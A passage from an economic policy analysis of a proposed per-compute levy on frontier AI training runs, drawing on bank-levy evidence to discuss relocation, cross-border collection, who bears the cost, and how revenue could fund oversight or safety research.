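Even if no company moved, a levy in one country could help untaxed companies elsewhere take the lead, as the FDIC's change helped foreign branches. At $1 million per block, a taxed developer can buy about 9 percent less compute than an untaxed one with the same budget. The largest runs grow about fivefold a year, so that gap equals roughly three weeks of growth. At $30 million per block, the untaxed developer can buy four times as much compute, a gap of about ten months.

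A modest levy would therefore shift the frontier only if an untaxed rival was very close behind, but a levy large enough to slow training substantially could shift it even if the rival was well behind. This is a problem for anyone who believes that one run raises the probability of catastrophe by about one in a million, since that belief implies a rate of about $34 million per block.

The levy could still reduce danger overall even if taxed developers lost their lead. Suppose they give up ten blocks because of the levy, and untaxed rivals add two in response. If the rivals' blocks are three times as dangerous, the two new blocks do as much harm as six of the old ones, so the levy still removes 40 percent of the danger it was meant to remove. It does more harm than good only if the rivals' blocks are more than five times as dangerous. If rivals add five blocks instead of two, that threshold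 falls to twice as dangerous.

Neither number is known. Rivals might add no blocks, because a leader that slows down gives them less to chase and less to copy. In Gan's model, the other two labs ease off slightly when one slows down. Rivals might also speed up because they could now win. Developers outside the levy are not necessarily more careless than those inside it. A country that taxed training might be home to the most reckless company, and its rivals abroad might face stricter safety laws. The objection is strongest when a careful country with a narrow lead taxes its developers and other countries don't tax theirs. Anyone who makes the objection should say which rivals they have in mind and why those rivals would be more dangerous.

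### Collecting the levy across borders

A government could collect the levy when a company buys advanced chips, wherever the buyer plans to install them, so moving a data centre would not avoid it. Nvidia and AMD set a partial precedent for collecting money on chip sales in August 2025, when they agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China, though that payment was unrelated to the danger of training.

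Most chips never take part in a frontier run, so a fair version would refund the tax on other uses. To raise a net $100 million from the stylised run, the government would collect $1.25 billion when the developer bought the chips and refund about $1.15 billion over five years as the developer showed that they were being used for other work. This would shift the burden of proof from the government to the owner, who would have to show that a chip had not been used for frontier training. But the developer would have to pay more than ten times the final levy upfront, and the system would miss chips that the developer already owned and chips from countries that didn't take part.

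A government could also require any company that sells a model in its market to pay the levy on the compute used to train it, wherever the training took place. The EU is applying the same idea to carbon, with a charge on imports such as steel and cement from 2026. Its AI Act already covers foreign models, so their developers have some experience of reporting to a government on training done elsewhere.

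If every country charged the full levy, a developer selling in ten of them would pay $1 billion in levies on a run that should be charged $100 million. Each country could instead charge in proportion to its share of the developer's sales, so a country with 40 percent of them would collect $40 million. The developer would then owe the full levy only if all its markets took part, and a country with few customers would have little influence over the size of the run. A charge on sales also misses models that a company keeps for its own research, and it is hard to apply to models that anyone can download, because there may be no sale to charge for.

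Joint adoption would deal with relocation most directly, but bank levies offer mixed evidence on whether to expect it. European countries at first taxed bank borrowing separately, at rates from 0.02 percent to 0.4 percent. The EU later required all its members to charge banks for a fund to deal with failures. The early levies survived until then, but the members already shared a legislature and a court. The United States and Europe reached no such agreement with each other.

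Fewer countries would need to agree on an AI levy, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. If those two adopted the same rate, the advantage of training elsewhere would largely disappear. Countries can also put pressure on those that stay out, as the global minimum corporate tax does by letting participants collect some of the tax that another country fails to charge. That pressure has limits, though. In June 2025, the other members of the G7 agreed to spare American companies from the main parts of the tax after the United States objected.

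China and the United States would also have to trust each other's figures. Bank levies are calculated from audited accounts that investors and regulators use for other purposes, but governments might treat the size of a training run as a military secret. A joint levy would therefore need inspectors, or reliable records of where the chips were, so that each country could be sure the other was charging its own developers.

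## Who would pay: evidence on pass-through

A company that pays a tax can try to recover the money by charging its customers more or by paying its suppliers and staff less. Economists call the final division of the cost the incidence of the tax, and the share that customers bear through higher prices the pass-through. For a training levy, incidence determines how much the charge raises the price of AI services, lowers the value of developers' shares or reduces chipmakers' profits.

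### How a market divides a tax

When many sellers compete, the side of the market that can more easily walk away pays less of a tax on each unit sold:

share passed on to customers = responsiveness of supply ÷ (responsiveness of supply + responsiveness of demand)

Responsiveness, which economists call elasticity, is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 percent. Suppose a 1 percent higher price leads paint factories to make 3 percent more paint and customers to buy 1 percent less. Customers then pay three-quarters of a tax on paint, so a tax of $25 a batch raises the price by about $18.75 and the factories absorb the other $6.25. If the government taxes only one factory out of many, that factory absorbs nearly all of the tax because its customers can buy the same paint elsewhere.

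In this theory, who bears a tax doesn't depend on whether the law charges the buyer or the seller. Spain came close to testing this in 2018, when it moved a mortgage tax from borrowers to banks without changing the rate. *Who Truly Bears Bank Taxes* finds that banks recovered some but not all of the tax from borrowers. They recovered more from people with low incomes and people with few other banks nearby.

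Market power can raise or lower the share of a tax that sellers pass on to customers. If each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by the same number of units, a single seller passes on half of a per-unit tax, however sensitive its customers are to price. Three equal sellers of the same product pass on three-quarters, and ten pass on 91 percent.

If each 1 percent on the price instead loses the same percentage of sales, the formula is

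pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (number of sellers × responsiveness of demand))

With three sellers and a demand responsiveness of 2, a $1 tax raises the price by $1.20. With a responsiveness of 1, it raises the price by $1.50. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2013), in *Incidence of Bank Levy and Bank Market Power*, use this version of the model to predict that banks will recover a levy mainly from the customers least able to leave. The prediction is plausible, but it depends on how demand falls as prices rise. If demand is linear, a single seller passes on half of the tax to captive and mobile customers alike.

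### Why a levy on a run is different

All these formulas describe a tax on each unit sold, such as a token tax. A training levy falls on a run before the model has any customers, and its size doesn't depend on how many the model later attracts.

Suppose a developer sells access to a finished model in packages that each cost $4 to serve. The table compares a $100 million levy on the model's training run with a $1 tax on each package.

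| Price per package | Packages sold | Profit with no tax | Profit after the levy on the run | Profit with a $1 tax per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 115 million | $575 million | $475 million | $460 million |
| $10 | 100 million | $600 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $11 | 84 million | $588 million | $488 million | $504 million |
| $12 | 70 million | $560 million | $460 million | $490 million |

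The levy is $100 million at every price, so the developer earns the most by keeping the price at $10 and paying the whole levy itself. The tax on packages raises the most profitable price to $11 because it adds to the cost of each sale. The profits in the table leave out the cost of the training run, which the developer has also already paid.

The nearest evidence for this argument comes from taxes on profit. The price that earns a bank the most before a profit tax also earns it the most afterwards, so the tax gives the bank no reason to change its prices. Several studies had nevertheless found that banks passed corporate income tax on to customers. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk reproduced those results but attributed them to reverse causation. Banks with wide margins make more profit and so pay more tax, which links margins to taxes even if the tax doesn't affect prices. After they corrected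 for this, the estimated pass-through disappeared.

A training levy affects customers with a delay, by changing developers' future training runs. A developer might make its next run smaller, start it later or abandon it. Customers would then pay more for a given level of ability than they would without the levy, or wait longer for it.

The largest price increases could come from a developer dropping out. Suppose four similar developers each need a $1 billion training run, and each would earn $1.05 billion from its model after the cost of serving customers. A levy of $100 million makes the fourth developer's run unprofitable, so it drops out. In a standard model with the straight-line demand described above, the remaining three each earn about $1.64 billion, and the gap between their price and the cost of serving a customer widens by a quarter. Customers lose, while the three remaining developers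 gain even after paying the levy. The example shows that a fixed charge can cost customers more than it raises, though few real developers may be so close to dropping out.

The fixed-cost argument also assumes that the developer already charges the most profitable price. Companies trying to win customers in a new market often charge less than that and treat the lost profit as an investment. A levy that left such a developer short of cash could lead it to cut that investment by raising prices immediately.

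### Hungary's locked-in borrowers

Most bank levies are more like a tax on each unit sold than a tax on training runs, because a bank that borrows or lends more owes more. The evidence on them is therefore a better guide to a token tax, or to a charge on the compute that serves customers, than to a levy on training, but it still helps show which customers end up paying.

Hungary is the best-known case because it introduced a very high levy in 2010 and charged small banks much less than large ones: 0.15 percent of assets for banks with less than about €185 million, and 0.53 percent for larger banks. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk used the central bank's confidential monthly records from March 2008 to September 2012 to compare the two groups before and after the levy. If the groups' interest rates had moved together before the levy and large banks' rates then rose relative to small banks'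 rates, the levy is a likely reason.

| Change at large banks relative to small ones, in percentage points | Commercial banks only | With cooperative banks added |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and fee margin, per year | +0.84 | +0.24 |
| Rate on existing home loans in forints | +1.08 | +0.57 |
| Rate on existing home loans in foreign currency | +0.57 | +0.44 |
| Rate on new home loans in forints | No clear change | No clear change |
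| Rate on small business loans in forints | No clear change | −0.49 |

Households with existing mortgages paid more, while new borrowers and companies did not. At the time, Hungarian banks could raise the rate on an existing household loan without the borrower's consent, and they charged high fees for early repayment. Switching banks did little to help, because the new bank could raise its rate too.

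Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk conclude that banks passed on the whole levy, but their estimates support only some pass-through, not a precise share. Large banks paid about 0.38 points more than small ones and their margin rose by 0.84 points, so they recovered about 220 percent of the difference. With cooperative banks in the comparison, the figure is about 60 percent. Even the first estimate has a margin of error from about a third of the difference to four times it. In the version published in 2017, Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk say only that banks were "likely" to have shifted the tax, and that the result depends on large and small banks having followed common trends. The years studied included a financial crisis and a near-ban on new mortgages in foreign currency, which could easily have affected the two groups differently.

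The levy's design also makes the result harder to explain. Hungary based each bank's bill on its 2009 assets, so a loan made in 2011 did not raise the bill. In principle, a fixed cost like this, or like a levy on a finished training run, should not have affected interest rates. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk argue that banks soon came to see the levy as permanent and expected the government to update the base.

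That explains why a bank might charge more for new loans, but banks raised rates on existing ones. If they could have done this at any time, it is odd that they had not done so already. Perhaps the levy gave them a justification that customers and politicians would accept, or perhaps losses made them more willing to use their existing pricing power. Either explanation would mean that a company with captive customers can respond to a fixed charge by raising prices, whatever the textbook model predicts, and AI companies might do the same.

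### Exemptions decide who gains

Kogler's *On the Incidence of Bank Levies* (2019) examined banks in 23 EU countries from 2007 to 2013 and found that levies led banks to charge borrowers higher interest rates. The increase was larger in markets with few banks and smaller at banks with plenty of capital. In a 2016 draft, Kogler called the average increase "moderate".

Levies also raised the interest that banks paid savers. Most European levies taxed borrowing but partly exempted deposits, so banks competed harder for deposits. Poland's levy, introduced in February 2016, lowered the interest paid to some depositors because it taxed assets, including the loans that banks made with deposits. *The consequences of the bank levy in Poland* (Kapuściński, 2022) found that banks subject to the levy paid companies less on their deposits than other banks did, with no reliable change for households' deposits.

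Kapuściński compared banks that owed the Polish levy with those that did not, using data up to September 2020. The levy applies to assets above 4 billion zlotys, after subtracting capital and government bonds, at 0.0366 percent a month, or about 0.44 percent a year. A bank would have to charge 0.44 percentage points more on a loan to recover the full levy. Rates rose on home loans but not clearly on consumer or company loans. There was also little sign that banks' profits fell, although 0.44 percent is large for a business that might earn 1 percent a year on its assets.

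Banks avoided part of the levy instead of passing it all on to borrowers. Poland measures a bank's assets on the last day of each month, so banks shrank their balance sheets for that day and held more government bonds, which the levy doesn't cover. In the market for overnight loans between banks, a bank lending over the last night of the month would have needed about 13 extra percentage points of annual interest to recover a month's levy from that night alone. Rates rose by only 0.06 to 0.09 points, and banks made fewer of these loans. A tax can shrink a market without much effect on its prices when customers have alternatives.

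*Yet another estimate of the consequences of the bank levy* (Kapuściński, 2026) repeated the exercise with a newer statistical method, which allows for the levy affecting different banks at different times. The results were much the same, with lower deposit rates, higher rates on home loans and no effect on profits. But *The macroeconomic costs of the bank tax* (Borsuk, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) used records of individual loans and found that the levy hurt banks' performance and that companies dependent on the taxed banks invested and produced less. If so, some of the cost fell on people who had never borrowed from those banks, such as the companies' workers and suppliers. Nobody has fully reconciled the conflicting findings on bank profits.

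Poland's parliament has since voted to raise the tax on banks' profits and cut the monthly levy on their assets to 0.0329 percent in 2027 and 0.0293 percent in 2028 (Notes from Poland, *Polish parliament approves corporate income tax hike for banks*, 2025). If profit taxes don't affect prices, the change should move some of the burden from borrowers to shareholders.

### Australia and the banks that waited

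The Australian government announced its bank levy without warning on May 9, 2017, and from July charged the five largest banks 0.06 percent a year on some of their liabilities. It also ordered the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) to monitor mortgage prices until June 2018, with powers to demand internal documents.

The ACCC found no evidence that the banks had changed prices specifically to recover the levy, according to *Lack of transparency stifles mortgage price competition*, its summary of the final report. But the banks knew the ACCC was watching. The ACCC's *Mortgage pricing not strongly competitive*, on the interim findings, says one bank had considered when it could pass on the cost, including dates after the inquiry ended.

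Mortgage rates also rose at the time for a reason other than the levy. In March 2017 the banking regulator limited new interest-only lending, and in June all five banks subject to the levy raised rates on interest-only loans, including existing ones. The four largest expected to gain more than A$1.1 billion from this in their 2018 financial year. That was about 70 percent of a year's levy, which the government expected to raise A$6.2 billion over four years, or about A$1.55 billion a year. The ACCC attributed the increases to the regulator's limits and weak competition. But the extra revenue left the banks with less need to raise rates to recover the levy, and their internal documents can't show what they would have done without it.

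Australian borrowers had some of the same weaknesses as Hungarian ones. Existing customers on standard variable rates at the four largest banks paid up to 0.32 percentage points more than new ones. Fewer than 4 percent of variable-rate mortgages at the five banks' main brands moved to another lender in the year to June 2018. The ACCC also cites a survey in which 70 percent of recent borrowers had obtained only one quote.

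Investors expected shareholders to pay for Australia's bank levy. Chronopoulos, Sobiech and Wilson (2018), in *The Australian Bank Levy*, compared the share prices of four affected banks with what general market movements would have predicted. The four lost about 5.2 percent of their value over the seven trading days around the announcement. That includes a 1.7 percent fall in the three days before anybody knew about the levy, which was indistinguishable from ordinary variation. From the announcement onwards, they lost 3.4 to 3.9 percent.

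A rough calculation suggests that investors expected bank shareholders to bear almost all of the levy. Australia's four largest banks were then worth about A$400 billion, so a loss of 3.4 to 3.9 percent is A$14 billion to A$16 billion. The levy cost about A$1.1 billion a year after company tax. The loss therefore equaled 13 or 14 years of that cost, which is close to the multiple of annual profit at which such banks trade. Four banks over a few days are a small sample, and investors may also have feared more surprise taxes on banks.

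The Parliamentary Budget Office has since assumed the reverse. Its *Increase to the rate of the Major Bank Levy by 10 percent* (2024), a costing prepared for a senator, assumed that banks would pass 75 percent of any increase on to customers through fees, mortgage rates and lower interest on savings. Its reasons were that banks can plan for a levy that everyone expects to continue, and that customers tend to pay in the longer run. The costing cites the Hungarian study and Kogler's but doesn't measure Australian prices after 2018. The 75 percent figure is a reasonable guess but shouldn't count as further evidence.

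### Why the estimates disagree

A few other studies allow a rough estimate of the share of a levy that firms pass on to customers. *Ad Hoc Bank Taxation and Credit Supply* (2024), published by Slovenia's central bank, examined a 2011 tax of 0.1 percent on banks' assets. For each percent of a bank's capital that the tax took, the bank raised its interest rate on loans to companies by 0.08 percentage points and lent them 0.5 percent less. If a bank's capital is 10 percent of its assets, the tax takes 1 percent of that capital, so the loan rate rises by 0.08 points, which is 80 percent of the 0.1 percent levy. If its capital is 8 percent of its assets, the pass-through is 100 percent.

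Slovenian banks passed the tax on to companies, but Hungarian banks did not. Hungarian lenders shared borrowers' credit records, so a small company there could show a new bank that it was a good risk. Companies pay more of the tax where it is harder for them to switch banks.

Comparing taxed banks with untaxed ones can also understate what customers paid, because it misses any increase the two groups shared. In Germany, savings and cooperative banks that owed the levy raised their lending rates by about 0.14 percentage points, and their untaxed local competitors raised theirs by about a third as much. But banks of that size generally owed a levy of only 0.02 percent, so the measured increase was about seven times the tax. A gap that large suggests that the estimate includes other effects as well, as the larger Hungarian one may.

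*How to Design a Bank Levy* (Hryckiewicz and Puławska, 2022) examines bank profits in Hungary and Germany between 2005 and 2015. If customers had paid the whole levy, profits would not have fallen, but they fell in both countries, and by more in Hungary, although banks recovered some of the cost. The main estimates compare each country's banks before and after the levy. In Hungary the period before it was mostly the crisis years, so the levy's effect is difficult to separate from the economy's, even though the estimates control for growth and inflation.

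The studies suggest that when a levy rose with each loan, customers usually paid a substantial part of it, probably more than half in the long run, and that those who could not easily switch banks paid the most. The timing depended on the market. Hungarian banks raised rates on existing mortgages within two years, while Australian banks had not openly recovered any of their levy after its first year.

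### Which AI customers could walk away

How much of a training levy a developer can recover by raising the price of a finished AI model depends on how much customers cut their purchases. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual sales spends $5 billion a year serving its customers and owes $100 million on the stylised run. If it raises prices by 1 percent and customers buy just as much, it recovers the full $100 million. If they buy 1 percent less, revenue stays about the same but serving costs fall by $50 million, so it recovers half. If they buy 2 percent less, revenue and serving costs both fall by about $100 million, and it recovers nothing.

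A 1 percent price rise would be hard to notice. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or roughly 0.7 percent a day, so the rise would cancel about a day and a half of progress. At $30 million per block, the levy would be $3 billion and prices would rise 30 percent, cancelling about five weeks of progress. A customer who always needs the newest model would notice the larger rise much more than one who is content with last year's.

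Companies that buy AI through an API resemble Hungary's corporate borrowers. Many can switch to another model by changing a few lines of code and repeating their tests. Prices in this market have fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2.50 for GPT-4o by August 2024. In June 2025 it cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent. A taxed developer would find it hard to raise API prices alone.

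Open-weight models make it even harder for developers to pass a levy on to customers. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download, and competing hosting companies sell access to them for little more than the cost of running the chips. If the levy doesn't apply to those developers, their models limit what taxed developers can charge for similar work. But open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so a developer with the most capable model has more freedom to raise prices for difficult tasks.

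If a levy did reach prices, subscribers and large organisations would probably pay more of it than programmers who use the programming interface. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription in February 2023 and still charged $20 two years later, while the price of its programming interface fell sharply. Subscribers benefited because the product improved a great deal, but competition evidently acted more slowly on the subscription. A company that has trained its staff on one assistant and connected it to its internal records will also accept a small price increase before it switches.

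### Investors, chipmakers and staff

In the short term, investors would bear most of a modest levy, because it falls on a training run that the developer has already decided to do. Ramzanali observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so the levy would add to losses that their investors are already covering.

If the government let companies deduct the levy from taxable profits, as Australia does for its banks, unprofitable developers would bear more of it than profitable rivals. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a $100 million levy would cost Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, $79 million after the deduction. A developer with no taxable profit would pay the full $100 million and could use the deduction only if it became profitable later.

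The Australian share prices also suggest that when a government announces a lasting levy, a company's current owners bear the expected cost of future payments too, because later buyers will pay less for the shares. Those payments could grow quickly for frontier developers. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the leader's bill at $1 million per block would rise from $100 million to $2.5 billion in two years.

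Chipmakers could afford to absorb much of a levy. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct production costs in the year to January 2025. Spread over the 200,000 chips in the stylised run, $100 million is $500 a chip, a small fraction of a price in the tens of thousands of dollars. But Nvidia would cut its prices only if the levy reduced demand for its chips, and other customers would buy many of the chips that a smaller run didn't need. Jones's tax would apply to every GPU, so buyers couldn't avoid it by using the chips for something else. If factories couldn't quickly change how many they made, the chipmaker would bear much of that tax.

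Staff might pay through lower salaries or less valuable shares. Researchers who know how to train frontier models are very scarce, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, as much as the whole levy on the stylised run. Pay that far above what they could earn in other fields can fall without their leaving, but it would fall only if the levy covered all the companies bidding for them. Otherwise an untaxed competitor would keep paying it. Just as savers gained from levies that exempted deposits, researchers who could get the same performance out of less training compute would gain, because they would be worth more to a taxed developer.

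At $1 million per block, the most likely result is that investors, including staff who own shares, pay most of the levy at first, and that customers who find it hard to switch pay a growing part over several years. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured pass-through for an AI developer. At $30 million per block, who pays would depend mostly on which developers stopped training, and customers could lose much more from weaker competition than from the levy itself.

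### If customers pay, has the levy failed?

Critics of bank levies often object that customers end up paying them. Gropp argues in *Taxes, banks and financial stability* that who pays should be judged against what the government wanted the tax to achieve. Passing the levy on to customers defeats its purpose if the government wanted shareholders to pay for past rescues. But if the aim was to reduce a harmful activity, higher prices are one way the tax works, because the customers who value the product least stop buying it.

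A developer that recovers its levy from customers still has the same incentive to train less. Suppose it raises prices by 1 percent, loses no customers, and the extra revenue covers the whole $100 million levy. The next block of compute still costs $11 million instead of $10 million. The incentive depends on the charge for that next block, regardless of who pays for the first hundred. The incentive would weaken only if the levy made the extra block more valuable, for example because rivals also trained less and customers would pay more for a model that stood out.

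Higher prices do much less to reduce the dangers. They discourage ordinary use first, because a customer who summarises documents all day spends far more than someone who needs a few hundred answers to plan an attack. The attacker is unlikely to be put off by paying 1 percent more, or even 30 percent.

Prices also have no effect on harm that happens before a sale. Thieves could steal a model during training, or its developer could lose control of it during testing. A developer might also keep its strongest model for its own research, leaving no customers to pass the levy on to. The developer and its investors would then have to cover the levy from other income, and the levy could reduce the danger only by changing what the developer decided to train.

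## What the revenue could do

A levy makes the next block of compute more expensive however the government uses the $100 million from the stylised run. That choice affects the developer's incentive only if the developer gets some of the money back for each block it uses.

Some uses of the levy's revenue would directly reduce the danger from frontier AI training. Others could increase it by changing what developers expect to happen after a disaster or by giving officials a reason to want more training.

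### The general budget

Britain treated its bank levy as ordinary revenue. The government wanted about £2.5 billion a year, and when receipts fell short it raised the rate, from 0.088 percent in 2012 to 0.21 percent in 2015. It based these increases on budget needs, not on any new estimate of the harm from bank borrowing. A training levy would be open to the same pressure, because if it succeeded in getting developers to train less, a finance ministry would see a shortfall in revenue.

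At first the levy would raise too little to tempt anyone. If five developers each did the stylised run in a year, it would raise $500 million, enough to fund the US federal government for about 40 minutes. But if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the same rate would raise $12.5 billion two years later.

In the United States, a levy is also easier to pass because it raises money. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax legislation by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. Under a Senate rule, senators can strike out provisions of such a bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A levy would be allowed, and a programme that spent the proceeds probably would be too. Compulsory safety testing probably would not, so Congress could pass the tax without the rules that ought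 to go with it.

### A fund for the next failure

Germany put the revenue from its bank levy into a fund for dealing with failing banks, and the European Union later built a much larger one. The EU's fund reached its target of 1 percent of insured deposits in the participating countries at the end of 2023, with about €78 billion. The authority that runs it collected no regular contributions in 2024, even though banks' borrowing could still do harm. A corrective charge has to continue for as long as the activity does harm, but a charge meant to fill a fund stops when the fund is full, as it did for most American banks between 1996 and 2006.

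Regulators can at least set a sensible target for a bank fund, because they know roughly what past failures cost. They can also refill the fund after failures drain it. The FDIC's fund was almost $21 billion in deficit at the end of 2009, and the agency covered the gap by making banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

A fund for AI catastrophes could not insure against extinction, the case that matters most. Ten years of levies at $500 million a year would raise $5 billion, while the death of everyone in the United States would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion at the official value of a life. Even if the fund were large enough, nobody would be left after extinction to pay out the money or receive it. The levy can still work as a price on risk, because the developer pays before the training run.

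A fund could help somewhat after smaller disasters. New York's RAISE Act counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A $5 billion fund could compensate the victims of an incident near those thresholds. But the US government can quickly borrow $5 billion, so the main benefit would be that developers had paid instead of taxpayers. Spending the money on prevention would probably do more good.

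### Paying for oversight

American tobacco companies pay for their own regulation. Congress fixes the total, which has been $712 million a year since 2019, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides it among six classes of product. The FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class* assigns 84 percent of the 2026 total to cigarettes. Within each class, the agency bills companies every quarter by market share, according to its *Tobacco User Fees*. A company with 40 percent of the cigarette market would owe about $60 million a quarter.

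These fees have had three problems that an AI fee could share. First, the money arrived before the staff did. The FDA spent less than half of the $1.1 billion it collected from 2009 to 2012, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. By the end of 2013, it had spent nearly 81 percent of a larger total.

Congress also limited the fees to six classes of product, and the market has since shifted toward e-cigarettes, which are not among them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (2020) concluded that only Congress could make e-cigarette manufacturers pay. A Senate bill introduced in the current U.S. Congress would extend the fees to every class and raise the total to $826.2 million in 2027. Until something like it passes, cigarette companies are paying for a regulator that also has to oversee vaping. As capable models became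 cheaper to train, an AI fee limited to developers with large training runs would leave a similar gap.

A regulator can also come to depend on its payers. Between 2021 and 2026, the FDA's total fee revenue grew by more than 30 percent and its funding from Congress by about 2 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*. If an AI regulator's whole budget came from the levy, it would lose money whenever developers trained less, so it would have a reason to want them not to cut back. Congress could avoid this by giving the regulator a fixed sum and sending the rest of the levy's revenue to the general budget.

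New York's RAISE Act charges large frontier developers for the state's oversight office. Under the section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), these developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" to cover the full cost of administering the law. Once the law takes effect, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have registered and paid. A company that doesn't pay on time can owe a penalty equal to the unpaid amount.

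The state is billing for actual expenses, so it should not build up a surplus as the FDA did. Those expenses are probably small so far, since the office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration on November 10 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

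The section doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Dividing a fixed cost can pay for inspectors, but it can't serve as a corrective tax. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, and training a larger model wouldn't raise any company's share. If the state instead divided the bill by training compute and each company used 100 blocks, one more block would add about $16,000 to a company's share, compared with $1 million under the example levy. It would also lower the other four companies' bills by about $4,000 each.

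A levy would easily raise enough to pay those inspectors, and it would need them more than most taxes do, because someone has to check the FLOP count and judge how careful each developer is. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with private companies for people who can do this.

### Compute for safety research

The government could also spend the money on making AI safer, which is what Jones had in mind when he asked about a tax on GPUs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where extra compute for safety research should come from. A lab can take it from its customers, who get slower or scarcer service, or from capability research, which delays stronger models.

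The model keeps the 18-month takeoff, the 5 percent safety share and the 75 percent baseline risk from Gan's model of three racing labs, but replaces the three labs with one that a regulator can direct. This lab uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers. The regulator minimizes the probability of catastrophe under two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability can arrive more than a year late.

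Gan assumes that half of the lab's learning about safety happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking one percentage point of compute from capability research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers. The difference arises because taking the point from research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days, which gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, while taking it from customers leaves the schedule for new models unchanged.

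Taking compute from capability research may also make customers lose more service than taking it from them directly, because it delays the end of the takeoff. After the takeoff, the lab no longer needs compute for capability research. If all of that compute can go to customers, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and each day of delay postpones the increase. In that case, taking compute from customers during the takeoff removes about a third more hazard for each unit of service they lose. If none of the freed compute can serve customers, because the lab built it for training and can't adapt it, they lose much less from delay, and capability research becomes the better source by about the same margin. The two sources are equally good when customers can use about 64 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff.

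Timing matters more than the source at this budget. If customers give up enough services to hold safety research's share of compute at 14.8 percent instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If they give up the same value of services but the lab does most of the extra safety work early, it falls to 51 percent. That plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the takeoff, measured by capability. Safety knowledge gained early helps protect the lab throughout the rest of the takeoff, and customers lose less while the lab's compute and models are still modest. When the probability starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

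These figures describe scenarios, like those for the racing labs. Gan's value for safety research is a judgement, set so that a year's pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. When Gan assumes instead that it continues, the probability under a constant rule is 99 percent, even with the extra safety research.

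Who should give up compute also depends on the assumptions. Capability research should contribute, however the freed compute is used, if customers could be asked to give up more than about 30 percent of their services or if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that a lab like that should find the compute by slowing its capability work. However, the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share going to research could be below 64 percent.

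In Gan's model, the regulator moves compute directly, without prices or taxes. Still, a training levy that paid for safety research would take resources mainly from capability research, while a token tax would take them mainly from customers. Based on Anthropic's accounts, the levy looks like the better way to fund safety research.

A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute would need about $3.9 billion a year to raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent, but the $100 million levy on the stylised run would pay for only a quarter of one percentage point. Raising the full $3.9 billion from one such run a year would take a levy of about $39 million per block, which is close to the rate that a one-in-a-million risk implies. Jones's estimates of how much a society should spend on safety are larger still.

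The government might also pay for research that the company would have done anyway. To rule this out, it would need to know how much the company was already doing. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, but that estimate relies on rough labels for a single week. Grants to outside researchers avoid this problem, and every lab can use their published results, but outsiders often lack access to the strongest models. Either way, the right amount to spend on safety research depends on what the next dollar achieves, and the levy's revenue would match that amount only by coincidence.

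### A promise of rescue or a licence

Companies that pay into a fund for failures may come to expect that it will rescue them. In 2010, a US Senate bill would have made the largest financial firms pay $50 billion into a fund for winding up failed ones. Opponents called it a bailout fund, and the Senate removed it from the bill. The law that passed instead collects the money from surviving firms after a failure.

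Some evidence supports the opponents. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance, especially where interest rates were deregulated and institutions were weak. The effect was stronger where the insurer had collected a fund in advance. But deposit insurance is a promise to pay, and most bank levies came with no such promise. Australian bank shares fell by roughly the full cost of that country's levy, which is weak evidence against the opponents, because the fall should have been smaller if investors had thought the banks were buying a guarantee.

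Rescuing an AI developer would mean that the government paid the damages from an accident that the company survived. A developer that expected a rescue would have less reason to prevent accidents. The simplest precaution is to keep the revenue out of any fund set aside for developers. If there is a fund, it should pay victims and then recover the money from the company responsible.

The worry about a licence comes from an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where some parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) describe it in *A Fine Is a Price*. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for being more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose to about twice their earlier rate, and they stayed there when the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. Parents had seemingly felt before the fine that they were imposing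 on the teachers, and afterwards that they were buying a cheap service.

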